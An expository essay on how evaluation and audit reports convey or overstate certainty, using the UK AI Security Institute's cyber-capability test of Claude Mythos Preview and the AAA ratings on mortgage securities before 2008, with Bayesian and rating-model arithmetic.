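# How evaluation and audit reports convey certainty to decision-makers, and how they can state their own limits

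## What a report tells its reader, and why readers rely on it

An evaluation or audit report states what one party concluded after examining something (a bond, a company's accounts, an aircraft, an AI model), so that other people can act on the conclusion. Those people are investors, regulators, ministers, boards and customers. They see the conclusion, usually in a compact form, but seldom the tests behind it.

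A report can convey certainty through a score, a label or a named methodology. A score is a number on a scale, such as a benchmark result or the forecast cost of a bill. A label is a category that stands for a longer judgement, such as the AAA that rating agencies gave to the safest bonds or the clean opinion that an auditor signs on a company's accounts. Auditors distinguish three kinds of opinion that are not clean (qualified, adverse and a disclaimer), but readers who ask only whether the opinion is clean treat it as pass-fail. A named methodology is a procedure, such as a safety case, a standard or a benchmark, that the author cites by name as the ground for the conclusion. A reader who recognises the name tends to assume that somebody has done the work behind it.

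The epistemic weight of a report is how far its evidence should move a reader's belief in its claim. Readers over-rely on a report when they act as if its evidence were stronger or broader than it is. Compact forms, such as a one-word rating, have no fixed weight. The same word can rest on ten years of failure data or one afternoon of testing, and readers can't tell which from the word alone.

### One finding, from test to decision

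In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model with advanced skills in attacking computer systems. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests such models, ran it on "The Last Ones", a simulated corporate network that an attacker takes over in 32 steps. AISI estimates that this would take a human 20 hours. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, the model was the first to finish all 32 steps, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model.

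AISI stated the test's limits alongside the result. The network had no active defenders or defensive software, setting off alarms carried no penalty, and the exercise assumed that the attacker was already inside the network. AISI therefore concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended company systems, but wrote that it "cannot say for sure" whether the model could attack well-defended ones.

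Three successes in ten attempts give a success rate of 30%. This is a point estimate, a single number without a range. A confidence interval adds a range, calculated by a method that would capture the true value in a stated share of repeated samples, often 95%. Here the exact 95% interval runs from about 7% to about 65%. Because AISI published the counts, readers can calculate this interval, which they couldn't do from the percentage alone. The interval accounts only for chance variation between attempts on this one network. A thousand more attempts would narrow it to a few percentage points but would provide no evidence about defended networks.

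Press coverage of the post varied. Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows "unprecedented" attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute* put "unprecedented" in quotation marks, though the word does not appear in AISI's post. Tom Quinn, writing for the technology site Digit, thought it was still unclear whether the model posed a fundamental threat. Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos's offensive capabilities and limits* and The Decoder both reported the three successes in ten attempts and the absence of defenders. Their articles were of ordinary length, so brevity alone does not explain why other coverage left out such details.

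On 15 April the technology secretary and the security minister wrote an open letter to business leaders, *AI cyber threats* (Kendall and Jarvis, 2026). They reported that AISI had found the model "substantially more capable at cyber offence" than any it had assessed before. They did not mention the number of attempts or that the network was undefended. They added that the capabilities of frontier models were doubling every 4 months, compared with every 8 months previously.

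AISI's later paper *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives its February estimate of the doubling time as 4.7 months, with a range of 4.1 to 5.0 depending on which single model is left out. The estimate tracks the length of the tasks that models complete with 80% reliability, measured by how long the tasks take human experts. The tasks came from a narrow set of cyber exercises, and the models could process only a limited amount of text. Mythos Preview and one other new model had since exceeded that trend, so "4 months" may not overstate the speed. But "frontier model capabilities" covers far more than the cyber tasks AISI measured.

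Six days after the ministers' letter, Natalie Black of Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, wrote to operators of essential services. Her letter, *Cyber Security implications of Frontier AI* (Black, 2026), summarised AISI's finding as "incrementally more capable". Within a week, the two letters had described the same evaluation's finding with "substantially" and "incrementally", and AISI's post uses neither word. Black also told the operators that Ofcom expected them to take measures in line with the National Cyber Security Centre's Cyber Assessment Framework.

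The missing caveats probably didn't mislead anyone on this decision. AISI had recommended security updates, access controls and logging, and the ministers and Ofcom asked for much the same. A firm with poor basic security should fix it whichever adverb is right. The caveats would matter a great deal to a bank that already has round-the-clock monitoring and must decide whether the model justifies emergency spending, because AISI's test provides almost no evidence on that question.

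The qualification about which model was tested also turned out to be worth keeping, because AISI later tested a newer version under the same name. AISI reports that the newer version took over the network in 6 of 10 attempts and completed a second range that the earlier version had failed.

### How qualifications disappear

Hill (2026) describes this kind of drift in general terms in *Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments*. In his example, an analyst reports with moderate confidence that option A performs best if demand stays above a certain level and a certain supplier remains available. Some steps later, the board reads that analysis has identified option A as optimal, though each person along the way may have shortened the text reasonably. Hill calls this "qualification attrition", the loss of assumptions, caveats or dissent as people summarise a finding on its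 way to a decision.

Hill does not blame shortening as such. A one-page summary can keep every condition that matters, and a two-hundred-page report can bury them. He looks instead at the person who authorises the decision, and asks which of the grounds for it that person can still reach, understand and challenge. The distance between those grounds and the ones a sound decision needs is what he calls the formation–authorisation gap. By this standard Black's letter comes off better than its wording suggests, since it linked to AISI's post and any operator could have read about the missing defenders. (Whether many did is another matter.)

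Extra checking at the end of the chain does little to close the gap. In a second paper, *Judgement in the Age of Jev* (2026), Hill points out that a reviewer who receives a summary without its caveat cannot restore the caveat, however careful the review. Agreement among reviewers can also mislead. Hill cites an experiment in which nine AI models, acting as judges, provided about as much information as two independent votes on the tasks tested.

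All of this is theory so far. Hill ran no experiment, and he says his account should count only as a synthesis of older ideas if lost qualifications turn out to explain no more than ordinary differences in the quality of decision-making do. The Mythos letters fit his description of the process, but they are weak evidence that the process does harm.

### How much a pass should change belief

Suppose that 90% of the AI systems developers submit for approval are safe, and that 95% of safe systems and 40% of unsafe ones pass a certain test. A buyer learns that a system has passed.

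Suppose 900 of 1,000 such systems are safe and 100 are unsafe. If 855 of the safe systems and 40 of the unsafe ones pass, then 40 of the 895 systems that pass, or about 4.5%, are unsafe. Before the test, the buyer faced a 10% chance of an unsafe system, so the pass has roughly halved the risk. That reduction is useful, but much smaller than the word "passed" suggests. Suppose instead that the test were stricter, and only 5% of unsafe systems passed it.

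| Unsafe systems that pass | Safe passes per 1,000 systems | Unsafe passes per 1,000 systems | Chance that a passing system is unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 855 | 40 | 4.5% |
| 5% | 855 | 5 | 0.6% |

Both tests produce the same certificate. The general rule, a form of Bayes' theorem, works with odds:

odds of safe after a pass = odds of safe before × (share of safe systems that pass ÷ share of unsafe systems that pass)

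With the lax test, the last factor is 95 ÷ 40, or about 2.4, and odds of 9 to 1 become about 21 to 1. With the strict test, the factor is 19 and the odds become 171 to 1. This factor measures how strongly a pass supports the claim that the system is safe. If unsafe systems passed as often as safe ones, it would equal 1, and the certificate would give no evidence of safety.

The chance that a passing system is unsafe also depends on how many of the submitted systems are safe. If only half were, a system that passed the lax test would still have about a 30% chance of being unsafe. A developer who advertises that "95% of safe systems pass" therefore tells the buyer very little. The buyer also needs the false-pass rate, which is hard to measure because it requires testing systems already known to be unsafe.

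Auditors express something similar in words. They offer two levels of confidence, limited assurance and the higher reasonable assurance. For limited assurance, an auditor does less work, mostly enquiries and comparisons, and reports in the negative: nothing came up to suggest that the statement is materially wrong. For reasonable assurance, the auditor gathers more evidence and gives a positive opinion. Neither level is a guarantee, and neither comes with a false-pass rate, so a reader knows which is stronger but not by how much.

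### Manski's argument against "incredible certitude"

The economist Charles Manski has argued for years that policy analysts should stop giving exact answers they cannot support. He calls the habit "incredible certitude", using "incredible" literally to mean "not believable". In *Policy Analysis with Incredible Certitude*, Manski (2011) starts from the premise that conclusions follow from assumptions and data together. With the same data, an analyst can reach a stronger conclusion only by making stronger assumptions, which make the conclusion less credible. He calls this the law of decreasing credibility. On this view, an exact forecast may be precise mainly because of its assumptions rather than its data.

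Manski's main case is the Congressional Budget Office, which estimates the cost of bills for the US Congress. In March 2010 it forecast that the pending health-care legislation would cut federal deficits by $138 billion over ten years. Its twenty-five-page letter gave no range for that figure, and newspapers largely repeated it as fact. For the following decade, the Office offered only a "broad range" in the same letter, between a quarter and a half of one percent of GDP. Manski observes that nothing happens in year ten to make the budget unknowable. Doctors and patients could change their behaviour as soon as the law passed. The ten-year figure, however, has a formal role in the budget process. Manski proposes that the Office publish a low and a high score for each bill, and in later work suggests using the 10th and 90th percentiles of the possible outcomes.

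The usual objection to reporting a range is that decision-makers cannot use one. The econometrician Jerry Hausman told Manski in 1988, "You can't give the client a bound. The client needs a point." Manski answers that most ordinary people give sensible probabilities when researchers ask for them, and he sees no reason to expect less of policy makers. He returned to the question in *The Lure of Incredible Certitude* (2018) and considered two arguments that seem harder to dismiss. The first is that treating one scenario as the truth saves effort. The second is that a shared number helps a group coordinate when its members would each handle uncertainty differently. He grants these some appeal in limited settings, but warns that simplifying a decision around a bad number may make it worse.

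Manski makes a strong case that the scores are fragile. He offers much less evidence that Congress would decide better with ranges, and presents that as something he would like to believe. Ranges and caveats can fail readers too. *Dealing with uncertainties in environmental burden of disease assessment* warns that a lengthy report on every possible uncertainty will not necessarily help policy makers, and advises scientists to pick out the uncertainties that bear on the choice at hand. An academic interviewed for *Perspectives on econometric modelling to inform policy*, a study of the UK debate on minimum alcohol prices, asked only that a minister acknowledge that a figure such as 40 fewer deaths came from a model, and did not expect the minister to add "plus or minus 35".

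### Why readers rely on a label, and when they are right to

Some readers rely on a label because a rule or contract requires it, largely regardless of what they think of the evidence. Kendall and Jarvis urged firms to write the requirements of Cyber Essentials, a government-backed security certificate, into their supply chains, and noted that small organisations with the certificate can get free cyber insurance. If a customer makes the certificate a condition, a supplier without it loses the contract, however good its security. Whoever wrote the requirement would have to change it, because better wording on the certificate would not help.

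Other readers have no practical way to check a report. A shareholder with a few hundred shares is not going to count the stock in a company's warehouses, and sensibly relies on the auditor. Hill similarly argues that requiring executives to reconstruct every operation of a model would be neither feasible nor necessarily informative. More caveats are of little use to readers who cannot follow them up. These readers need grounds for trusting the checker, such as its independence, its record of false passes, and a second party with the access to repeat a sample of the work.

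Other readers misunderstand the form. Schwartz and Waters (2026), in *Real-World AI Evaluation*, give the example of an AI model with an "11% hallucination rate", where a hallucination is a statement the model has made up. They write that reports of such figures rarely specify 11% of what, for whom, or under which conditions, and a manager may take the figure as a forecast for their own office. Clearer wording and better formats can help, and experiments on readers of climate and intelligence reports have tested some of them.

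A single purchasing manager can rely on a report for all three reasons at once, and each reason needs its own remedy. A reformer who notices only the confusion will rewrite the report's text and leave the purchasing rule in place.

Relying on a label can still be reasonable. Scientists at the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) often hear that decision-makers want "safe" or "not safe" rather than a probability. *The principles and methods behind EFSA's Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis* replies that "safe" implies some acceptable level of certainty, and that an unqualified verdict is fine once somebody has defined that level. The test must also have addressed the reader's own question, and the remaining risk must suit the stakes. A 4.5% chance that a system is unsafe may be tolerable for a tool that sorts internal email, where mistakes surface within a day and anyone can switch it off, but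 passing the same test would not be enough for software that sets drug doses in a hospital.

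## The AAA rating on mortgage securities

A credit rating is an agency's judgement of how likely a borrower is to repay a debt in full and on time. Three firms, Moody's, Standard & Poor's (S&P) and Fitch, issue most of the world's ratings. Their scales run from AAA, which Moody's writes as Aaa, down through AA, A and BBB to the speculative or "junk" grades, which start at BB. For most of their history the agencies mainly rated the bonds of individual borrowers, but they later used the same scales for structured securities, which banks build out of many smaller debts such as home loans. Moody's alone rated $4.7 trillion of mortgage-backed securities between 2000 and 2007, according to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's *Credit Ratings and the Financial Crisis* (2010). The US Congress set up the commission to explain the 2008 crash.

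The AAA grade is a three-letter label that comes with no range or conditions, and many investors treated it as a sign that they had nothing left to check.

### How a pool of risky debts produces a AAA bond

To create a structured security, a bank first pools a large number of loans by moving them into a separate legal entity. The entity then sells investors claims on the borrowers' payments, called tranches, which are ranked by priority. The junior tranche absorbs the first losses, and the senior tranche loses money only after losses have wiped out the tranches below it.

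Coval, Jurek and Stafford (2009), in *The Economics of Structured Finance*, explain the effect with a pool of two bonds. Each bond pays $1, or nothing if it defaults, and has a 10% chance of default. Investors can buy a junior or a senior claim on the pool, each promising $1. If one bond defaults, the junior claim pays nothing and the senior claim still pays $1. The senior claim fails only if both bonds default. If defaults are independent, the chance of that is 10% × 10%, or 1%, and the chance that at least one bond defaults, causing the junior claim to fail, is 19%. The two claims' chances of failure add up to 20%, the same as for the two original bonds, so tranching redistributes the risk without reducing the total.

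With three such bonds and three claims, the safest claim fails 0.1% of the time, the middle one 2.8% and the most junior 27.1%. Two of the three claims are therefore safer than any bond in the pool. Banks applied the same logic to pools of thousands of mortgages.

The 1% figure depends on the two bonds defaulting independently. If they always default together, the senior claim fails whenever either bond does, which is 10% of the time, and the pooling has achieved nothing. Between these extremes, the chance follows from the definition of correlation:

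chance that both bonds default = p² + c × p × (1 − p)

Here p is each bond's chance of default and c is the correlation between the defaults, from 0 (independent) to 1 (always together). With p at 10%, the formula gives:

| Correlation between defaults | Chance that the senior claim fails |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% |
| 0.1 | 1.9% |
| 0.2 | 2.8% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% |
| 1 | 10.0% |

An analyst who assumes the two bonds default independently when the correlation is really 0.1 understates the senior claim's risk by almost half. Studying either bond alone would not reveal the mistake, because each still defaults 10% of the time.

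### Repackaging the junior claims

A junior claim with a 19% chance of failure is hard to sell to cautious investors, but a bank can combine it with an identical junior claim from a second pool and divide the pair into tranches again. The new senior claim fails only if both junior claims fail. If the pools are independent, the chance of that is 19% × 19%, or 3.6%, so the new senior claim looks almost three times safer than the original bonds, even though it is made from junior claims. Bankers call a security that repackages bonds or tranches a collateralised debt obligation, or CDO.

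Now suppose that each bond in the first pool is matched with one in the second, and the two always default together. The two junior claims then also fail together, so the new "senior" claim fails 19% of the time, nearly twice as often as the raw bonds. Perfect correlation is an extreme case, but the mortgages in these pools were often made in the same regions and years, so a fall in local house prices could hit many of them at once.

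In a more realistic simulation, Coval and colleagues created 40 pools of 100 bonds. Each bond had a 5% chance of defaulting within five years, investors recovered half the value of a defaulted bond, and the correlation within each pool was 0.2. The senior tranche of each pool lost money only if the pool lost more than 12% of its value, and it earned a AAA rating. The middle tranche absorbed losses between 6% and 12% and earned the lowest investment grade. The researchers then pooled the 40 middle tranches and divided the new pool at the same points. With the original inputs, both its senior and middle tranches earned AAA. The table shows how the ratings, without plus and minus signs, changed as the underlying bonds became more likely to default.

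| Tranche | 5% | 7.5% | 10% | 12.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senior, ordinary pool | AAA | AAA | A | BBB |
| Senior, repackaged pool | AAA | AAA | AAA | B |
| Middle, repackaged pool | AAA | BBB | Below the scale | Below the scale |

Raising the default chance from 5% to 7.5% would have moved the underlying bonds only within the BB grade, but it took the repackaged middle tranche from AAA to BBB. When the default chance doubled to 10%, the senior tranche of an ordinary pool lost 0.01% of its expected payoff, while the repackaged middle tranche lost half. The researchers chose inputs to resemble common deals rather than to fit any particular one, so the exact grades matter less than the differences between the rows. An investor who saw only the AAA rating could not have told these tranches apart.

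Repackaging was also becoming normal. By Moody's count, the share of CDOs backed by other structured securities rose from 2.6% in 1998 to 55% in 2006.

### A corporate label on a new product

The AAA grade had earned its reputation for safety on corporate bonds. Based on Fitch's historical data, a AAA corporate bond had a 0.19% chance of defaulting within ten years. The rating agencies had decades of data on corporate defaults, covering several recessions. They could also rate each company separately, because an investor in one company's bond does not need to know whether other companies will default in the same year.

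Neither advantage carried over to mortgage securities. Lending to subprime borrowers, whose credit fell below the standard set by the government-sponsored mortgage agencies, grew from $96.8 billion in 1996 to about $600 billion in 2006. Most of these loans were too recent to have a useful default record, and the borrowers' average credit quality was falling as lending expanded. The rating agencies also had to estimate how likely the loans were to default together, which they had been able to ignore when rating corporate debt.

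Assigning the grades also took great precision. Fitch's ten investment grades covered annual default rates from 0.02% to 0.75%, with AAA at 0.02% and the next grade down at 0.06%. To tell whether a new kind of security belonged in AAA or the grade below, an agency needed far better data than anyone had for subprime loans.

Robert Rodriguez, the head of the investment firm First Pacific Advisors, described a March 2007 call in which his colleague asked Fitch what drove its rating model. Fitch's staff named borrowers' credit scores and house prices, which the model assumed would keep rising by a few percent a year. They said the model would start to break down if prices stayed flat and would break down completely if prices fell by 1% or 2% for an extended period. The damage might then reach the AA or AAA tranches. Fitch's staff therefore knew that the AAA grade depended on this assumption about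 house prices, and an investor could learn this by asking, but the rating did not show it.

Issuers had good reason to want mortgage securities rated on the same scale as corporate bonds. Many investors could buy only securities with certain ratings, and a AAA rating meant they didn't have to study a complicated contract. Coval and colleagues write that the shared scale created an "illusion of comparability". Roughly 60% of structured products worldwide carried AAA ratings, compared with less than 1% of corporate issues.

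The agencies usually reply that their ratings only rank borrowers from safer to riskier and do not promise any particular default rate. This fairly describes much of their corporate work but fits structured products badly. Fitch used the historical default rate of each grade as an input to its own model for rating CDOs, and a ranking alone can't provide the probabilities such a model needs. Even as a ranking, a single scale implies that a AAA mortgage security is at least as safe as a AA company bond.

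Even with a perfectly accurate default rate, a rating would not have shown whether losses were likely to come in a recession. A company often defaults because of its own bad luck, such as a failed product. Pooling averages out that sort of luck, so the senior tranche of a large pool defaults mainly when the whole economy does badly. A corporate bond and a senior tranche can therefore have the same rating and the same chance of default, even though the tranche's losses are more concentrated in recessions, when a bank's other assets are also losing value and it is least able to absorb them.

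### What happened to the AAA securities

House prices fell across the United States from 2006, and mortgage defaults rose sharply. About 83% of the mortgage securities that Moody's rated Aaa in 2006 later lost that rating, according to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission (cited in Pollanen, 2026, *When AAA Satisfies Nothing*). CDOs did worse, and Moody's eventually cut more than 80% of its Aaa-rated CDO bonds from 2006 and 2007 to junk. Moody's downgraded 36,346 structured tranches of all kinds in 2007 and 2008, and nearly a third of them had been AAA (Benmelech and Dlugosz, 2009, *The Credit Rating Crisis*).

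Later research suggests, however, that losses on the mortgage securities were smaller than the downgrades imply. NBER's *Evaluating the Role of Credit Ratings in the 2008 Crisis* summarises work by Juan Ospina and Harald Uhlig, who tracked mortgage securities that had no government backing until the end of 2013. They put total losses at less than $350 billion, or about 6.5% of the securities' value before the crisis, and found that AAA-rated subprime securities did comparatively well. They conclude that wrongly rated mortgage securities may have contributed less to the crisis than commonly claimed. Their figures exclude the CDOs, where the ratings failed worst.

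These losses were still far larger than buyers had expected from a AAA grade. Ospina and Uhlig put average losses on the AAA securities at under 6%. A AAA company bond has a 0.19% chance of default over ten years, and about half its value can be recovered after a default, so its expected loss is about 0.1%. Even a 3% loss would be thirty times that. Someone who bought AAA mortgage securities and held them for years could have earned a modest return, but a bank that had to report their market value in 2008, or post them as collateral, could have been ruined in the meantime.

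### Could any analysis have supported AAA?

Pollanen, a mathematician at Trent University in Canada, argues in an April 2026 preprint that the data available before the crisis could not have supported a AAA grade on these securities, whoever analysed them. Most other explanations of the failure assume that better models or more honest agencies would have got the ratings right.

His argument runs the odds rule for updating on a pass backwards, from the reliability that a label implies to the evidence it would need. Let p be the share of candidate tranches that will turn out sound, and t the share of AAA-rated tranches that the label implies will be sound. The factor that has to lift the odds from p/(1 − p) to t/(1 − t) is what Pollanen calls discrimination, the share of sound tranches that receive AAA divided by the share of unsound tranches that receive it:

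required discrimination = t/(1 − t) × (1 − p)/p

If AAA means 99.99% reliability and half the candidates are sound, the agency needs a discrimination of 9,999, or about 10,000. An agency that gave AAA to 90% of the sound tranches could then give it to no more than 9 in every 100,000 unsound ones. The requirement changes greatly with both inputs:

| Share of candidates that are sound (p) | t = 99% | t = 99.9% | t = 99.99% |
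|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 231 | 2,331 | 23,331 |
| 50% | 99 | 999 | 9,999 |
| 90% | 11 | 111 | 1,111 |
| 99% | 1 | 10 | 101 |

Pollanen proves that no procedure can discriminate better than the most telling piece of evidence in its data allows. He assumes, rather than measures, a ceiling of 100 for mortgage CDOs. The figure comes from published models that predict which borrowers will default. The best of them rank a randomly chosen good borrower above a randomly chosen bad one about 90% of the time. If the scores of good and bad borrowers follow bell curves of equal width, such a model reaches a discrimination of about 101 when it wrongly passes one bad borrower in 1,000. The 99.99% target requires a hundred times as much discrimination. A target of 99.9%, which Pollanen says is closer to the historical record of AAA company bonds, requires about ten times as much.

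Few companies try for a AAA rating on their bonds unless they are very strong, so perhaps 99% of the candidates are sound. The same formula then requires a discrimination of only about 101, which is at least in the range of what good models achieve.

The formula is sound, but its inputs are open to question. If the good lender in Pollanen's model is stricter and passes only one bad borrower in 10,000, the discrimination rises from 101 to 283, and scores may not follow a bell curve at such extremes. The published models also predict how borrowers behave, whereas a AAA tranche has a cushion of junior claims beneath it. Pollanen acknowledges that a thicker cushion can raise the ceiling without any new data, because it changes what has to go wrong before the tranche fails. His result therefore applies to the tranches that banks sold and does not rule out a smaller, better-protected AAA tranche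 from the same mortgages.

He also treats AAA as a statement of probability, which the agencies dispute, and he measures failure differently for company bonds and CDOs. His 99.9% for company bonds is the share that avoided default. He counts a CDO tranche as a failure if an agency cuts it to junk within five years, though it may still repay in full.

The weakest input may be p, the share of candidates that survive. Pollanen sets it at 50% because most AAA tranches from these years later failed, and he calls this generous. But those failures shared one cause, a nationwide fall in house prices, so they are closer to one bad event than to thousands of separate ones. Someone in 2005 who thought such a fall unlikely might have expected 95% of the candidates to survive. With p at 95%, a 99.9% target requires a discrimination of only 53, which is within Pollanen's assumed ceiling. The right figure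 depended on the chance of a national housing crash, which an agency could not learn by sorting good tranches from bad ones more carefully.

Moody's chief executive, Raymond McDaniel, defended the ratings on similar grounds in *Testimony of Raymond W. McDaniel*. He told a Senate committee that loans from 2006 at first performed much like subprime loans during the 2000 and 2001 recessions. He said the Aaa securities would have had enough protection to withstand that if the economy had not deteriorated in an "unprecedented and unanticipated" way. If he is right, the rating always carried a condition that buyers would have found useful to know, roughly that nothing much worse than 2001 would happen.

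Pollanen's preprint shifts the burden of proof to the agencies, though it does not prove that AAA was impossible. The agencies would have needed evidence that they could separate sound tranches from unsound ones by a factor of hundreds or thousands. No research published at the time showed anything close to that ability.

### Whether buyers looked past the rating

The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission concluded in its final report that major firms and investors "blindly relied" on the rating agencies. Citigroup's chief executive told the commission that a large holding of highly rated mortgage securities would "not in any way have excited my attention". But testimony given after a disaster is a poor guide to how thousands of investors behaved, and the prices they paid are better evidence.

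*Essays on Securitization and the Resolution of Financial Distress* (Adelino, 2010) examined 67,412 mortgage securities that US issuers sold between 2003 and 2007. It calculated each security's yield spread at issue, the extra interest it paid over a government bond of similar length. If buyers knew something not reflected in the rating, they should have demanded more interest on the weaker securities within each grade, and those securities should have performed worse later.

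Across the whole sample, moving from a low spread (the 25th percentile) to a high one (the 75th) raised the probability of a later downgrade by 12% to 18%, and of a fall to the near-default grades by 23% to 33%. All of this predictive power came from the grades below AAA. Among AAA securities, which made up about 90% of the value in the sample, the spread did not predict which ones the agencies would later downgrade.

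Adelino suggests that the AAA and lower tranches had different buyers. Specialised mortgage funds and CDO managers bought many of the lower tranches, and they had reason to study the loans because they would take the early losses. Among the main buyers of AAA tranches were the government-sponsored mortgage agencies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, and investment vehicles that banks had set up to profit from cheap short-term borrowing. The lower tranches protected AAA holders less reliably than the rating implied, but some of these buyers thought the protection was large enough to make detailed study of the loans unnecessary.

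Adelino did not find a pattern among AAA tranches, which is weaker evidence than finding one. AAA tranches came in many varieties, and their spreads also reflected the risk that homeowners would repay early. These differences could have hidden a weak signal about credit quality. Adelino found the same contrast between AAA and lower-rated securities when he looked at fixed-rate and floating-rate securities separately, which makes this explanation less likely but does not rule it out.

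Ashcraft, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues (2011), in *Credit Ratings and Security Prices in the Subprime MBS Market*, compared subprime securities that had similar loans and structures but different ratings. They found that prices still followed the ratings closely, although the differences in rating were much less useful for predicting defaults. Buyers therefore paid more for a better rating even where it added little information. The researchers call their evidence preliminary.

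*Are All Ratings Created Equal* (He, Qian and Strahan, 2011) found that between 2004 and 2006 large issuers had to offer higher initial yields than small ones, even on AAA tranches. Buyers apparently suspected that the agencies were more lenient with their biggest customers, and wanted higher yields to compensate. Some AAA buyers therefore did not rely blindly on the rating, but there is no sign that they could tell which AAA securities would fail, and the extra yield was far too small to cover the losses that followed.

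### Fees, shopping and rules

The issuer of a security pays the agency that rates it, so an agency that gives a disappointing grade may lose the issuer's next deal. By 2006, structured products brought in 44% of Moody's revenue, compared with 32% from corporate bonds. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees the agencies, found that some agency staff understood the problem. One analyst complained that her firm's model missed half of a deal's risk and wrote that the deal "could be structured by cows and we would rate it".

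The fact that issuers pay for ratings does not easily explain the failure of AAA mortgage securities by itself, because companies also pay for the ratings on their own bonds, and AAA company bonds held up well. In 2005 a committee of central bankers judged that the conflict of interest was unlikely to be much worse for structured products, since an agency that inflated its ratings would damage its reputation. The forecast was wrong, probably because reputation is a weaker restraint when a security is new and its risk depends on a few assumptions that nobody can check. An agency can then be generous for years before any defaults expose it. A small number of large banks also brought most of the deals, so each had more influence over the agencies than a company that issues a bond now and then.

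Rating shopping could inflate grades even if every agency were honest. If three agencies make independent errors in assessing the same tranche, an issuer who sees all three provisional grades and pays only for the highest will, on average, publish one that is too high. Benmelech and Dlugosz found that tranches rated by a single agency later fared worse than those rated by several, which is consistent with issuers dropping the less favourable ratings. Other differences between those deals might also explain the pattern.

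Regulation gave banks another reason to buy AAA securities, which would have applied even if their own analysts doubted the ratings. Under the international rules known as Basel I and II, a bank needed only half as much capital to hold a AAA security as to hold other investment-grade ones. Structured AAA securities also paid slightly more interest than AAA company bonds, so a bank could earn more while holding less capital.

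These explanations are compatible with each other and with Pollanen's argument. Weak data left room for generous assumptions, the fees rewarded agencies for making them, and the capital rules ensured buyers for the resulting securities. *Understanding the Securitization of Subprime Mortgage Credit* (Ashcraft and Schuermann, 2008) lists seven points between the borrower and the final investor at which one party may know more than another. Describing the rating's uncertainty accurately would have helped with only some of them.

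### What changed after 2008

Section 939A of the Dodd-Frank Act, the US financial reform law of July 2010, required federal agencies to remove credit ratings from their regulations and substitute their own standards of creditworthiness. US bank regulators now use a formula to set the capital a bank must hold against a tranche, based on how much loss the tranches beneath it can absorb, how many of the underlying loans are in arrears, and how much capital those loans would need on their own. A AAA rating no longer reduces a US bank's capital requirement by itself, so the law removed one reason for banks to rely on ratings.

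Critics doubt that the replacements use better information than the ratings did. The formula does not distinguish careful lending from careless lending until borrowers start to miss payments, whereas a rating agency can at least examine the loans beforehand. Small banks have few people to analyze credit themselves and may end up using the ratings anyway. The law also does not change private contracts, so a pension fund whose mandate permits only AAA bonds must still follow the rating.

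US state insurance regulators, whom section 939A does not cover, had already stopped using ratings to set capital for insurers' mortgage securities at the end of 2009. They commissioned loss forecasts from the asset manager PIMCO instead. They compared the forecast loss on each security with the value at which the insurer carried it, so an insurer that had already written down a bond needed less capital to keep it. This test was more informative than a letter grade, but it made the whole industry dependent on one forecaster's model.

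In October 2010 the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates the financial regulators of the major economies, published non-binding principles for reducing reliance on credit ratings. It asked authorities to remove or replace references to ratings wherever possible, and said that banks and investors should make their own credit assessments rather than rely on ratings mechanically. The board's 2014 review found uneven progress across countries and parts of the financial industry. The Basel rules still let banks use ratings to set capital for structured securities in countries that permit it, largely because regulators have struggled to agree on a substitute that is as simple and covers as many securities.

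A European Union regulation of 2009 requires agencies to add a symbol to their ratings of structured products. The agencies chose "sf", so a top-rated mortgage tranche is now graded "AAA (sf)". US regulators had proposed a similar mark in 2008, and Coval and colleagues thought investors should treat it as a warning label.

Readers can see from the "(sf)" symbol that the security is not a company bond, which directly addresses the false comparison, but they can't see how uncertain the rating is. In the simulation above, the sturdy senior tranche of an ordinary pool and the fragile middle tranche of a repackaged one would both have been rated "AAA (sf)". It is also hard to show that the symbol changed what anyone bought. Structured AAA securities pay more interest than AAA company bonds today, but they already did before the crisis, when the two had identical labels.

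Moody's took a more ambitious approach and began publishing two additions to its structured finance ratings. A V Score graded the uncertainty behind a rating on a five-point scale from low to high, based on factors such as the quality of the historical data and the complexity of the deal. Parameter sensitivities showed how many steps lower the initial rating would have been if important inputs, such as expected losses on the loans, had been worse. Moody's stressed that the sensitivities were not forecasts of downgrades.

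Parameter sensitivities come closest of all the remedies to showing what the AAA grade left out. A reader of the simulation's results would have seen that when defaults rose by half, one AAA tranche stayed AAA and another dropped to BBB. But the usefulness of sensitivities depends on the range the agency tests. If Fitch had compared house prices rising by 2% a year with house prices rising by 4%, its table would have looked reassuring but omitted the case that mattered, a fall in prices. There is little evidence that buyers acted on Moody's figures, and no comparable housing crash has tested them since.

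Dodd-Frank made part of this idea compulsory in the United States. With each rating, an agency must publish the five assumptions that would affect it most if they proved false, and give examples of how each one matters. Pollanen suggests also stating how likely a security is to survive under different conditions, which a single grade does not convey. In his example, which uses invented numbers, a tranche has a 99.99% chance of surviving at the historical average correlation between defaults, but 92% under moderate stress and 65% under severe stress.

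Coval and colleagues proposed that the grade itself reflect the uncertainty. In the two-bond example, if an analyst thinks the correlation is equally likely to be 0 or 0.2, the senior claim's chance of failure is 1% in the first case and 2.8% in the second, an average of 1.9%. Rating the claim on this average would lower its grade, so even a buyer who never read the notes would be better informed. Far fewer securities would qualify for AAA, so issuers would probably resist.

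Issuers still pay for most ratings. In a 2011 article on a two-year Senate investigation, Banker & Tradesman noted that Dodd-Frank had done little to change this conflict of interest. The senators wanted the SEC to rank the agencies by the accuracy of their ratings. Congress had also asked the SEC to study a system in which an independent body would choose the agency for each structured product, but the SEC never adopted one. Since 2013, the European Union has required issuers of structured products to obtain at least two ratings. This makes it harder to shop for a favorable rating, but issuers still choose the agencies.

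### AAA ratings today

The largest test of the reformed system may be the collateralised loan obligation (CLO), which pools loans to heavily indebted companies and divides them into tranches. No AAA-rated CLO tranche has ever lost principal. The tranches below it, which absorb losses first, typically make up 35% to 38% of the pool, compared with 12% in the simulation by Coval and colleagues.

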